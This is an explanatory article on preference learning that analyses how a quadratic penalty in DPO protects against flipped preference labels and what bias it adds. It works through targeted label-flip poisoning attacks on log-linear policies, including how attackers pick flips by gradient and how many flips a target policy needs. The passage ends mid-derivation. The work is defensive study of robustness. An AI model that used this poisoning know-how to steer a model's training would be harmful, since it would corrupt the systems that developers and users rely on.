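# Quadratic penalties in preference optimisation: protection against wrong labels and the bias they add

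## Preference learning, wrong labels and the quadratic penalty

In preference learning, a language model learns from comparisons between pairs of answers, and some of those comparisons are labelled wrongly. A quadratic penalty is a term in the training objective that grows with the square of the distance between the model's parameters and a fixed starting point. It keeps the model closer to where it started, so wrong labels move it less.

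Anyone who trains on a preference dataset has to decide whether to add the quadratic penalty. The dataset probably contains mistakes, and someone may have tampered with it. But the penalty also weakens the pull of correct labels, so if the data are sound, it adds bias without any benefit. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) measured both effects in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They trained small policies on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset drawn from Reddit, and measured each policy's distance from one trained on the untouched labels. They used candidate-set KL, a divergence between two policies' probabilities over a fixed list of 100 possible answers per prompt; lower is closer. After an adversary had reversed 30% of the labels to steer the policy, the penalty reduced the distance from 0.289 to 0.130. On untouched labels,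 it increased the distance from zero to 0.069.

### From comparisons to a training loss

A preference pair is a prompt x with two answers, one labelled as preferred (y_w) and one as rejected (y_l). The Bradley–Terry model, which also serves for ranking sports teams from match results, turns such labels into something a model can fit. It gives each answer a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y), and lets the probability of a preference depend only on the gap between two scores:

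P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A score gap of zero gives even odds, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring response an 88% chance of being preferred. Under this model, about one in eight labels at a gap of 2 will go against the scores, so a label that does so is not in itself a sign of corruption.

The older way to use this model, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the policy (the language model, seen as a rule for choosing answers) to earn high reward. A coefficient β sets the price of drifting from the reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. They started from a known result: the best policy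 under that trade-off is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry compares two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is the margin,

z = β [log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))],

which measures how much more the policy favours the preferred answer than the reference does. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises the average of −log σ(z) over all pairs.

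Training normally starts at the reference policy, where every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. A margin of 2 lowers the loss to 0.13, and a margin of −2 raises it to 2.13. Each pair pushes its own margin upwards with strength 1 − σ(z), which is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.88 at a margin of −2. Pairs the policy still gets wrong therefore have the most influence, which is sensible when the labels are right but harmful when a label is flipped, so that the preferred and rejected answers have changed places. If the policy has correctly learned to favour the better answer by a margin of 2, a flipped copy of the pair has a margin of −2 and pushes the policy the wrong way about seven times as hard as the correct copy pushes it the right way.

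Exact results need a simpler policy than a full neural network. A log-linear policy describes each prompt and answer by a fixed list of features ψ(x, y) and makes the probability of an answer proportional to exp(ψ(x, y)·θ). Only the weights θ change in training. For pair i, write v_i = ψ(x, y_w) − ψ(x, y_l) for the difference in features between the two answers. The normalising constants cancel, and if the reference is itself log-linear with parameters θ_ref, the margin becomes

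z_i = β (θ − θ_ref)·v_i.

Yang and colleagues take their features from a frozen sentence encoder, so θ has 384 entries. In a full language model, the features also change during training, so results for log-linear policies are a guide but are not guaranteed to hold.

### What counts as a wrong label

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, treat a pair as wrongly annotated when its label favours the worse answer. For many pairs, however, neither answer is objectively better. *CleanRM* (2026) contrasts pairs where one answer breaks an explicit instruction, on which annotators agree, with pairs where one answer is practical and the other empathetic, on which both answers can be reasonable and the labels vary. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues more broadly that disagreement among annotators reflects a varied population and is worth preserving.

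This difficulty also affects estimates of how many labels are wrong. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an error-detection library over five public datasets, and it flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39.0% of HH-RLHF and 47.8% of SHP. For HH-RLHF, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, cite reports that over 25% of the feedback is inconsistent, so the count depends heavily on the method. If every flag in SHP marked an error, its labels would be little better than random, so many of the flags probably mark close calls.

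The pattern of wrong labels matters as much for training as their number. *PLC-DPO* (2026) flips labels at random in the usual way, swapping each pair independently with a set probability, from 0 to 30%. Such flips mostly weaken what the policy learns rather than change it. At the reference policy, every pair pushes equally hard on its own margin, so flipping 30% of labels at random reduces the average push to 40% of its original strength but keeps its direction, apart from chance variation.

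Labels can also be flipped on the most influential pairs. In a log-linear policy, these are the pairs whose two answers differ most in their features, since swapping two near-identical answers changes almost nothing. These flips are a stress test and are not chosen to produce a particular policy.

In a targeted attack, an adversary flips labels to push the trained policy toward a specific one, perhaps biased or harmful. The attack has an aim, which is the policy the adversary wants, and a size. The attack budget K is the largest number of pairs, out of N, that the defender assumes the adversary can flip. The defender may know K but does not know which pairs are affected. Yang and colleagues set K at 48,000 of 160,000 pairs, and describe that 30% as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common tampering is.

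With 48,000 labels flipped in each case, ordinary DPO ended at a candidate-set KL of 0.041 under random flips, 0.155 when the flips fell on the most influential pairs, and 0.289 under targeted flips. On this measure, targeted flips, which all push the model towards the same outcome, did seven times as much damage as random ones, so a dataset's error rate is a poor guide to how much protection it needs.

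### Steep bowls and shallow bowls

How far a given set of flipped labels moves the parameters depends on the shape of the loss. The average loss is like a bowl, with the parameters as a marble resting at the bottom. The gradient is the slope under the marble, and gradient descent, the basic training procedure, moves the marble downhill in small steps. The second derivative is the rate at which the slope changes as the marble moves, which is large in a steep bowl and small in a shallow one. Flipped labels tilt the bowl, and the same tilt moves the marble much farther in a shallow bowl than in a steep one.

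For the one-dimensional loss (μ/2)θ², adding a constant gradient of size g moves the minimum by g/μ. If g is 0.1, the minimum moves by 0.05 when μ is 2 and by 10 when μ is 0.01.

With many parameters the bowl can be steep in one direction and shallow in another, like a long trough. A loss f is μ-strongly convex on a region if, for any two points θ and θ′ in it,

f(θ′) ≥ f(θ) + ∇f(θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (μ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

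In words, the loss rises above its tangent at least as fast as a quadratic with second derivative μ. The largest μ that works, called the curvature here, is the smallest second derivative over the directions and region in which training moves. If L is the largest second derivative, the ratio κ = L/μ is the condition number. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) calls a problem with a large κ ill-conditioned, because gradient descent converges slowly on it. The opposite extreme is κ = 1, as for f(x) = x², where one gradient descent step of the right length lands exactly on the minimum (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

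μ determines how far a tilt can move the answer, whereas the condition number affects only how fast training converges. For example, the bowl 0.001x² has a perfect condition number of 1, but wrong labels can easily move its minimum far because μ is so small.

For a log-linear policy, pair i contributes β²σ(z_i)(1 − σ(z_i)) v_i v_iᵀ to the matrix of second derivatives, and reversing its label leaves that contribution unchanged. The curvature of the loss can be small for two reasons. Each pair adds curvature only along its own v_i, so the loss is nearly flat in directions that few pairs cover. The factor σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) also falls from 0.25 at a margin of zero to about 0.10 at 2 and below 0.01 at 5, so the loss flattens as the margins grow. If some direction in parameter space raises every margin, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the parameters move further in that direction. Yang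 and colleagues therefore assume that training stays within a bounded distance of θ_ref, where the curvature cannot vanish in directions the data cover.

### The penalty, and how λ differs from β

Regularised DPO minimises

average of −log σ(z_i(θ)) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖².

The added term pulls the parameters back toward their reference values. Its gradient, λ(θ − θ_ref), grows with distance, and its second derivative is λ in every direction and at every point. It therefore raises the curvature of the loss from μ to μ + λ, even where the data supply none. With β = 1 and features of length at most 1, the second derivative of the log-linear DPO loss never exceeds 1, so the λ of 0.001 that Yang and colleagues use caps the condition number κ at about 1,001, however little curvature the data supply. Other quadratic penalties act on margins or probability ratios instead of parameters.

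The DPO loss of Rafailov and colleagues has no quadratic penalty. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) include one in their version of the loss in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, with β inside the logarithm and λ outside. They sum the loss over pairs, whereas Yang and colleagues average it, so the two λ values can't be compared directly. With 160,000 pairs, a λ of 0.001 in the averaged form is equivalent to 160 in the summed form.

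The two coefficients are not interchangeable, although both can be described as keeping the model near the reference. β only scales the margin. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the loss, through the reference model. To reach a margin of 2, the gap between the two log-ratios must be 20 when β is 0.1 but only 2 when β is 1, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. However, the loss −log σ(z) never pulls a margin back down once the label supports it.

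For log-linear policies, a change of variable shows exactly how β and the quadratic penalty differ. Let u = β(θ − θ_ref). Then z_i = u·v_i, and β disappears from the unpenalised loss. Without the penalty, doubling β therefore halves the distance from the reference to the solution and leaves the direction unchanged, whether the labels are right or wrong, so it shrinks the effects of an attack and of honest data in the same proportion. In terms of u, the penalty is (λ/2β²)‖u‖², and it changes the direction of the solution from the reference. It restrains the parameters most in directions where the loss has low curvature. Those are the directions in which wrong labels can move the solution most, and also the ones in which correct preferences backed by little data have moved it.

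The rewriting shows that the effective strength of the penalty is λ/β², so a λ of 0.001 at β = 1 has the same relative effect as 0.00001 at β = 0.1. Copying λ from one set-up to another without checking β may therefore make the penalty a hundred times too strong or too weak.

### What "bias" means here

The clean solution θ* is the set of parameters that unregularised DPO reaches on correctly labelled data. Regularisation bias is how far the penalty moves the solution from θ* even when every label is correct. "Bias" here does not mean prejudice in the model's answers. It is also narrower than the usual statistical sense, the average error of an estimate relative to the truth, because θ* is only what one training method produces from one dataset.

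θ* is therefore a reference point, and not necessarily the best policy available. In the SHP experiments, the "clean" labels are the ones supplied with the dataset, and the detector used by Pan and colleagues flagged nearly half of them. Supplied labels can be a poor target. *RLTHF* (2025) reports a test in which researchers trained a reward model on the original human labels, then reversed every label that conflicted with the model's predictions. They reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a summarisation dataset. On both datasets, DPO improved more over the fine-tuned starting model when trained on the altered labels than when trained on the originals.

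A policy some distance from θ* can therefore give better or worse answers. Yang and colleagues make the same point about candidate-set KL, which measures deviation from the clean-DPO policy and does not directly measure response quality. The 0.069 that the penalty added on untouched labels is a distance, so only a separate test of the answers could show whether users would notice it.

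## Measuring the curvature: how far a flipped label can move the policy

Flipping a label swaps the two answers in a pair, which reverses the sign of the margin. The pair's loss changes from ℓ(z) to ℓ(−z), where ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)). The two losses differ by exactly the margin:

ℓ(−z) = log(1 + e^z) = log(e^z · (1 + e^(−z))) = ℓ(z) + z.

Training on a flipped pair is therefore the same as training on the correct pair with an extra term, z, added to the loss, and minimising z lowers the margin.

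*Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues, 2016) develops the consequences of this identity. It calls a loss "linear-odd" when ℓ(z) − ℓ(−z) is proportional to z, which is true of the logistic and squared losses but not the standard hinge loss. When the model is linear, the average of such a loss splits into a part that does not depend on the labels and a part that depends on them only through one vector. In log-linear DPO, that vector is the average of the feature differences v_i, each pointing from the rejected answer to the preferred one. With 384 features, the labels on all 160,000 SHP pairs affect the loss only through the 384 entries of this vector, so two attacks that flip different pairs have the same effect if they change the average by the same vector.

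Random flips weaken what the policy learns because they shrink the average vector but don't change the label-free part of the loss, which is ½[ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z)] averaged over pairs. That part is lowest when every margin is zero, so it pulls the policy back towards the reference.

### A flip pushes equally hard wherever the policy is

In a log-linear policy the margin is z_i = β(θ − θ_ref)·v_i, so the gradient of the extra term is βv_i at every θ. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) proved this in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* and built their attacks on it. They also ran the SHP experiments with the penalty.

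A correct pair pushes its margin up with strength 1 − σ(z), and its flipped copy pushes the margin down with strength σ(z). Replacing the correct pair with the flipped one therefore changes the push by the sum of the two strengths, which is 1 at any margin.

Flipping a label adds a term to the loss that is linear in θ, so it changes the gradient but not the second derivatives. A defender can therefore compute the second derivatives at any chosen θ from the suspect dataset, without knowing which labels are wrong.

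If the features have length at most 1, v_i has length at most 2. With β = 1, one flip among 160,000 pairs therefore changes the average gradient by at most 0.0000125. Flipping 48,000 pairs could change it by up to 0.6, but only if every v_i had length 2 and pointed the same way. A flip has no effect if the pair's two answers have identical features, which Yang and colleagues found in 35,256 pairs, or 22%, of the SHP data. The encoder reads the prompt followed by the answer and stops after 256 tokens, so long prompts probably left no room for the answers.

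The same limit on v_i sets a minimum number of flips for an attack. Let g† be the gradient of the clean loss, summed over pairs, at the parameters the adversary wants. The flips must cancel g† for training to settle there, and each contributes at most 2β, so the attack paper by Yang and colleagues gives a minimum of ‖g†‖/(2β) flips. Without a penalty, a developer can't double this minimum by halving β, because every pair's contribution to g† also has β as a factor.

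### From a push to a displacement

Write s for the average shift that a set A of flipped pairs causes:

s = (β/N) · (sum of v_i over the pairs in A).

Let F be the clean average loss and suppose it has a minimum at θ*, so that ∇F(θ*) = 0. Training on the attacked data ends at a different point, θ̃, where ∇F(θ̃) + s = 0. For a small move, the clean gradient at θ̃ is approximately H(θ̃ − θ*), where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives at θ*. Substituting gives the first-order displacement:

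θ̃ − θ* ≈ −H⁻¹s.

Multiplying by the inverse Hessian divides the push in each principal direction by the second derivative in that direction. Suppose the flipped labels push with strength 0.003 in each of two principal directions, whose second derivatives are 0.1 and 0.001. The parameters move by 0.03 in the first direction and by 3 in the second, where the curvature is lower.

For larger moves, the second derivatives change along the way. Replacing H with its average along the straight line from θ* to θ̃ makes the formula exact. If no second derivative on that line is smaller than μ, the parameters move at most ‖s‖/μ.

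Flipped labels are a risk in directions that the data cover thinly, where a few flipped pairs can push the policy and there is little curvature to resist them. A direction that no pair covers has no curvature at all, but no flip can push the policy along it because every v_i is perpendicular to it.

Patrini and colleagues had already derived a similar bound for random label noise. Their bound on the squared distance between the clean and noisy solutions is proportional to the noise rate and inversely proportional to the curvature. The bound on the distance itself therefore shrinks only with the square root of the noise rate, which makes it looser than ‖s‖/μ when few labels are wrong.

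Curvature can also help an attacker. If the chosen flips cancel g† except for a remainder of length ε, and the attacked loss has curvature m, training ends within ε/m of the attacker's target. Yang and colleagues use this bound to justify choosing flips by their gradients alone. Higher curvature means that a distant target takes more flips to reach, but an attacker who can make that many flips can also predict the result more accurately.

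In the SHP experiments, the direction of the pushes mattered more than their size. When Yang and colleagues flipped the labels of the 48,000 pairs with the longest v_i, unpenalised DPO ended 25.2 from θ*. When their targeted attack flipped the same number, it ended 30.7 from θ*, although only 42% of the flipped pairs were among those with the longest v_i.

However, distance between parameters is a poor measure of distance between policies. Nika and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two log-linear policies is at most twice the distance between their parameters. For the targeted attack, this upper bound is 61, but the measured candidate-set KL was 0.289. The measured value is probably so much lower because much of the movement was in flat directions, where large changes in the parameters have little effect on the answers' scores.

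### Curvature disappears as margins grow

The logistic factor σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) in a pair's curvature is close to e^(−|z|) when the margin z is large, whether positive or negative. Each further unit of margin therefore reduces the factor by almost two thirds, and at a margin of 10 it is 0.000045.

If the data are separable, meaning that some direction raises every margin at once, the parameters keep moving as long as training continues. In the simplest case, every pair has the same v_i of length 1, with β = 1 and a learning rate of 0.25. With correct labels, the margin reaches about 5.5 after 1,000 steps and about 10.1 after 100,000, and keeps rising. If 30% of the labels are flipped, the margin settles at log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The gap between the clean and attacked runs therefore depends on when training stops, and no positive μ holds over the whole parameter space.

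This is consistent with Nika and colleagues' statement that their DPO loss is strongly convex. Their constant is the sum of λ and a data term, which contains the smallest logistic factor at the current parameters. As Yang and colleagues point out, that factor is positive at every finite point but has no positive lower bound across all of them, so only λ is guaranteed everywhere. The data term in Nika and colleagues' lemma also has β where differentiating the loss twice gives β². The two agree at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 the printed formula overstates the data's curvature tenfold.

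*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) shows that, without a penalty, log-linear DPO satisfies a weaker condition, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under a mild assumption on the data. This condition requires the squared gradient to be at least a fixed positive multiple of the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss. It is useful for proving that training lowers the loss quickly. But it allows parameters that are far apart to share the same lowest loss, so it doesn't limit how far the parameters can move.

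### The bounded region, and what happens without curvature

To get a positive μ from the data alone, Yang and colleagues assume that the clean and attacked runs both stay within a distance R of θ_ref. They justify this by noting that training starts at the reference, runs for a finite number of steps, and usually keeps the parameters' size under control. Within this distance, no margin can exceed βR times the length of the longest v_i, so the logistic factor has a positive minimum. They also assume that the pairs cover every direction in which training moves the parameters.

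Their counterexample shows why an assumption like this is necessary. The clean loss is zero everywhere, so it is convex and smooth but has no curvature, and the attack adds a constant gradient b. The clean run never moves, while the attacked run moves by ηb at every step, where η is the learning rate, so after T steps the two are ηT‖b‖ apart. At the SHP settings, η = 0.25 and T = 100,000, a gradient error of length 0.001 would put the runs 25 apart, and doubling the training time would double that distance.

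With curvature μ, each step multiplies the existing gap by at most 1 − ημ and then adds at most η‖b‖, so the gap can never exceed ‖b‖/μ. In the same example, μ = 0.001 would cap the gap at 1, however long training lasted.

The zero loss is an extreme case, since in log-linear DPO any pair that can push the parameters also adds some curvature. But a tiny positive μ limits the gap little more than μ = 0 does. If μ were 10⁻⁹, the cap would be 1,000,000, and the gap could still reach almost 25 within 100,000 steps. For the cap to noticeably limit the gap within a training run, μ must be well above 1/(ηT), which is 0.00004 at these settings.

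### Estimating μ

For a log-linear policy, the estimate that Yang and colleagues use is a product of three numbers:

μ = β² · (smallest logistic factor) · (smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance).

The feature covariance is the average of v_i v_iᵀ over all pairs, a 384 × 384 matrix in the SHP experiments. Its smallest eigenvalue measures how strongly the pairs cover the principal direction with the least coverage. The calculation should exclude any directions the pairs don't cover at all. The smallest logistic factor is the lowest value of σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) across all pairs and all points in the bounded region.

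Calculating an upper limit on μ requires no access to the data. The eigenvalues of the covariance add up to the average squared length of v_i, which is at most 4 when ‖v_i‖ ≤ 2. If the pairs cover all 384 directions, the average eigenvalue is at most 4/384, about 0.0104, and the smallest can't exceed the average. The logistic factor is at most 0.25, so with β = 1, μ is at most 0.25 × 0.0104, or about 0.0026. The 35,256 SHP pairs with identical features contribute nothing to the covariance, which lowers the limit to about 0.0020.

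Because μ is at most 0.0026, a penalty of λ = 0.001 raises the smallest second derivative by at least 38%. With the same features and β = 0.1, the limit on μ falls to 0.000026, and the same λ would be at least 38 times the curvature from the data.

The true μ is probably far below these limits. The smallest eigenvalue equals the average only if the feature differences cover all directions equally, which is unlikely for text embeddings. The logistic factor also depends heavily on R. The table shows the limit for β = 1 when the longest v_i has length 2.

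| Radius R | Largest possible margin | Smallest logistic factor | Upper limit on μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0026 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.0011 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0000005 |
| 20 | 40 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ |

The last row applies to SHP. The attack by Yang and colleagues targets the mirror image of θ* across θ_ref, about 40.3 from θ*. So θ* is about 20 from θ_ref, and R must be at least that large. Two answers to the same prompt probably have fairly similar features, so the longest v_i may be much shorter than 2. But even if its length is 1, the logistic factor at R = 20 could be as small as 2 × 10⁻⁹. The bounded-region assumption makes μ positive, but too small to give a useful guarantee at the distance training covers.

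The formula is pessimistic because it applies the worst factor, from one pair at one point, to the whole dataset. Suppose 99% of pairs have a margin of 1 and the rest a margin of 10. The formula uses the factor at 10, which is more than 4,000 times smaller than the factor at 1, even though nearly all the pairs supply substantial curvature.

A developer who wants a realistic figure can average the pairs' second-derivative matrices to get the Hessian, then compute its smallest eigenvalue at several points between θ_ref and the trained parameters. With a few hundred features, this takes little compute. It doesn't guarantee the curvature elsewhere in the region, but it shows whether λ is large or small compared with the curvature the data supply.

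### Why the theory stops at log-linear policies

The identity ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z holds for any policy, including a neural network. But a neural network's margin is not a linear function of its parameters, so the results that depend on linearity fail.

The gradient shift from a flip becomes

β [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)],

which generally changes as θ changes. A flip that barely matters at the start of training may matter a great deal later, and a ranking of pairs by their potential influence can go out of date. Computing the shift also requires a separate backward pass through the network for each pair, whereas the log-linear version requires only a subtraction of features.

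The extra term z now has second derivatives of its own, so flips change the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, and a defender can no longer measure the clean curvature from corrupted data. These second derivatives can also be negative, so the loss is not convex and may have several minima. Yang and colleagues note that a zero gradient at the attacker's target then shows that the target is a stationary point but not that it is the best solution, and that a small gradient there no longer implies that training ends nearby. The experiments in the later paper by Yang and colleagues provide evidence about the small neural policies they tested, but no guarantee supports the results.

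Training only the final layer of a language model doesn't make the margin linear in that layer's weights. The model normalises its probabilities at every token, and once two answers differ, their later tokens follow different text. The normalising constants for those tokens therefore no longer cancel. The log-linear policies in these experiments avoid this by scoring each answer as a whole.

A separate reward model fits the theory more closely. If the reward is a linear function of fixed features, flipping a label shifts the gradient of the reward-model loss by a constant vector, as in log-linear DPO. But the developer then trains a policy on that reward, and how an error in the reward affects the policy depends on the optimiser, the KL penalty and the type of policy.

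The quadratic penalty still adds λ to the second derivative of a neural policy's loss in every direction. This makes the loss convex in a region only if λ is larger than the magnitude of the most negative second derivative there, which the log-linear calculations don't estimate.

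## Working out what the penalty guarantees

At the distances SHP training covers, the bounded-region argument guarantees almost no curvature from the data. Any useful limit on an attack's effect must therefore depend on the curvature λ that the penalty adds.

### The effect on the Hessian

The second derivatives of (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖² form the matrix λI, where I is the identity matrix. Suppose u is a principal direction of the data's Hessian H, with second derivative h, so that Hu = hu. Then

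(H + λI)u = hu + λu = (h + λ)u.

The penalty leaves the principal directions unchanged and raises the second derivative along each by exactly λ, so the curvature becomes μ + λ. For log-linear DPO with features of length at most 1, the largest second derivative (the smoothness constant) is at most β², and the penalty raises this limit to β² + λ. Flipping labels does not change H, so both figures also hold on attacked data.

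The smoothness constant limits the learning rate. Near a minimum, a gradient descent step of size η multiplies the remaining distance along a principal direction by 1 − η(h + λ). If η is at most 1/(β² + λ), this factor is never negative, so the step doesn't overshoot in any direction. Steps up to twice that size can still converge, but the proof below needs the stricter limit. With β = 1 and λ = 0.001, the penalty lowers the limit only from 1 to 0.999, and the SHP experiments used a learning rate of 0.25.

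The penalty has a much larger effect on the condition number. When β = 1 and μ = 0.0001, κ is 1/0.0001 = 10,000 without the penalty and 1.001/0.0011, or about 910, with λ = 0.001. At the largest safe step, gradient descent takes about κ steps to reduce the error in the flattest direction by a factor of e, so training with the penalty needs about a tenth as many steps. If β is 0.1, every second derivative from the data is 100 times smaller, and the same λ reduces κ from 10,000 to about 11.

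### The stability bound

Yang and colleagues use the extra curvature to limit how far an attack can move the parameters. They compare two runs of gradient descent with the same starting point and learning rate. The clean run minimises F, the ordinary DPO loss on correct labels. The attacked run minimises G, the DPO loss on corrupted labels plus the penalty. Besides the bounded region of radius R, the proof assumes that both runs use the full dataset at every step. The SHP runs used random batches of 25,600 pairs, so the theorem describes them only approximately.

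The proof first shows that one step on G brings any two points closer together. Let x and y be two points in the region, and let M be the average Hessian of G along the line between them. The difference between their gradients is M(x − y), so after one step from each point the difference between the points is

(I − ηM)(x − y).

The eigenvalues of M lie between μ + λ and β² + λ. If η is at most 1/(β² + λ), the eigenvalues of I − ηM lie between 0 and 1 − η(μ + λ). One step therefore multiplies the distance between x and y by at most 1 − η(μ + λ).

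The two runs also follow different gradients. At any θ, the difference is

∇G(θ) − ∇F(θ) = s + λ(θ − θ_ref),

where s is the constant shift from the flipped labels. Let Δ be an upper limit on the gradient error that does not come from the penalty. For regularised DPO on the full dataset, Δ is the largest possible length of s, which is at most 2βK/N. Defences that remove or downweight pairs change Δ. The second term has length at most λR, because the clean run never goes further than R from the reference.

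Write d_t for the distance between the runs after t steps. To get from d_t to d_{t+1}, imagine taking a step on G from both runs' current positions, which shrinks the distance, and then correcting the clean run's step for the difference in gradients. The triangle inequality gives

d_{t+1} ≤ (1 − η(μ + λ)) d_t + η(Δ + λR).

The runs start together, so d_0 = 0. Applying the inequality T times produces a geometric sum:

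d_T ≤ η(Δ + λR) · [1 + q + q² + … + q^(T−1)], where q = 1 − η(μ + λ).

The sum in brackets equals (1 − q^T)/(η(μ + λ)). The learning rate cancels, and since 1 − q^T is less than 1,

‖θ_attacked − θ_clean‖ ≤ (Δ + λR)/(μ + λ).

This limit holds after every training step. The factor 1 − q^T also makes it tighter early on. With η = 0.25, λ = 0.001 and negligible μ, the gap is at most 22% of the limit in the first 1,000 steps and 63% in the first 4,000. By step 100,000, the factor is effectively 1.

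### From parameters to policies

A limit on the parameters also limits how much the answers' probabilities can differ. For a log-linear policy and a given prompt x, let A(θ) = log Σ_y exp(ψ(x, y)·θ), the logarithm of the normalising constant. The gradient of A is the policy's average feature vector, and its Hessian is the covariance of the features under the policy. If every feature vector has length at most 1, no eigenvalue of this covariance is above 1.

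The KL divergence between two log-linear policies is the gap between A and its tangent:

KL(π_θ ‖ π_θ′) = A(θ′) − A(θ) − ∇A(θ)·(θ′ − θ).

A function whose second derivatives are at most 1 rises above its tangent by at most half the squared distance. So the divergence is at most ½‖θ − θ′‖², and the stability bound becomes

KL ≤ ½ [(Δ + λR)/(μ + λ)]².

The argument also covers candidate-set KL, because restricting the policy to 100 answers changes only which terms enter the sum.

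This bound is tighter than the earlier bound of twice the distance when the parameters are less than 4 apart, and looser when they are farther apart. Both bounds are very conservative. Ordinary DPO reached a candidate-set KL of 0.289 under the targeted SHP attack, but the squared bound guarantees a KL that low only if the parameters are within 0.76 of θ*, about a fortieth of their actual distance.

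### The bound can't choose λ

The penalty appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the stability bound, so a larger λ might tighten or loosen it. Yang and colleagues note that the penalty need not improve the complete bound. They don't differentiate it with respect to λ, but doing so shows exactly when the penalty helps:

derivative = (μR − Δ)/(μ + λ)².

Whether the bound rises or falls as the penalty strength λ grows depends on the sign of μR − Δ, which doesn't contain λ. The bound therefore moves in only one direction or stays constant, so no intermediate strength makes it smaller than both extremes do.

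This happens because the bound is a weighted average of Δ/μ (the limit without a penalty), with weight μ, and R, with weight λ. Increasing λ therefore moves the bound towards R. The table shows both cases for μ = 0.0001 and R = 20.

| λ | Bound when Δ = 0.01 | Bound when Δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 60 | 15 |
| 0.001 | 27.3 | 19.1 |
| 0.01 | 20.8 | 19.9 |
| 0.1 | 20.1 | 20.0 |

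The penalty improves the bound only if Δ is greater than μR, which is 0.002 here. With 160,000 pairs and β = 1, flipping as few as 160 labels could cause a gradient error of that size if the feature differences for those pairs all had length 2 and pointed the same way.

Whenever the penalty improves the bound, the bound is still above R. The clean run never goes further than R from the reference policy, so a developer could guarantee a distance of at most R from the clean run by not training at all. The theorem therefore can't show that penalised training on suspect data is safer than keeping the reference policy.

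For a large attack, the bound can also be weaker than the limit its assumptions already imply. If both runs stay within R of θ_ref, they can't be more than 2R apart, which is 40 when R is 20. Flipping 30% of labels allows a Δ of up to 0.6, and with λ = 0.001 and negligible μ, the bound is 620. It falls below 40 only if λ exceeds about 0.03.

Distances measured on SHP show a similar pattern. The reference policy was about 20.2 from θ*. Under the targeted attack, ordinary DPO ended 30.7 away, while two methods that combined the penalty with removing or downweighting influential pairs ended 21.2 and 21.5 away. Both ended much closer to θ* than unprotected training did, but slightly farther away than with no training. Their answers may still have been better than the reference policy's, since this comparison covers only parameters.

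The bound has no optimum at an intermediate λ because it assumes the worst case in every direction. It divides the penalty's full pull toward the reference, λR, by the smallest curvature, as if the clean solution differed from the reference only in the flattest direction. An analysis that treats each direction separately can have an optimum at an intermediate λ.

### Protection from a few wrong labels

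Comparing two penalised runs, one on clean labels and one on attacked labels, separates the penalty's protection from its bias. The penalty has the same gradient in both objectives, so it cancels and removes the term λR. The distance between the two solutions is then at most Δ/(μ + λ), a bound that falls as λ grows. Even if the data contribute no curvature (μ = 0), the distance is at most Δ/λ. This bound doesn't need the bounded region, because the penalty's curvature is the same everywhere.

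One flip changes the average gradient by at most 2β/N, so it moves the penalised solution by at most 2β/(λN). Each unit of movement in the parameters changes a pair's margin by at most 2β. A single flip can therefore change any pair's margin by at most

4β²/(λN).

With β = 1, λ = 0.001 and N = 160,000, the limit is 0.025. The logistic loss changes by no more than the margin does, so the same limit applies to the loss on any pair, including pairs outside the training set.

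This is an instance of a classical result about regularised learning. A training method is stable if changing one example has little effect on what it learns. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) used stability to estimate how well a trained model will perform on new data, and analysed methods with quadratic and KL penalties. The lecture notes *Chapter 11 Algorithmic Stability* show that minimising an average loss over n examples plus (λ/2)‖h‖², where h is the learned function, has stability C²/(λn), and cite the 2002 paper for the proof. C limits how much a prediction can change per unit of change in h. Setting C = 2β gives the limit on the margin above.

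The classical theory covers a change to one example, but an attacker can change thousands. In the worst case the effects add up, so 40 flips could change a margin by 1, and 48,000 could change it by 1,200. The guarantee is useful against a few isolated mistakes but not against the SHP attacks.

### The cost of forcing a target policy

A developer may care more about how hard it is for an attacker to produce a particular harmful policy than about how far an attack moves the parameters. Nika and colleagues calculate how many preference pairs an attacker must add to a dataset to make regularised DPO learn a target policy. They assume a powerful attacker who has full knowledge of the training set-up and can write a pair with any desired difference in features.

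The penalty sets a minimum cost because it pulls the parameters back, and the pairs have to balance that pull. In the summed loss that Nika and colleagues use, training settles at θ only if

Σ (1 − σ(z_i)) βv_i = λ(θ − θ_ref).

Taking the dot product of both sides with θ − θ_ref turns each βv_i into that pair's margin:

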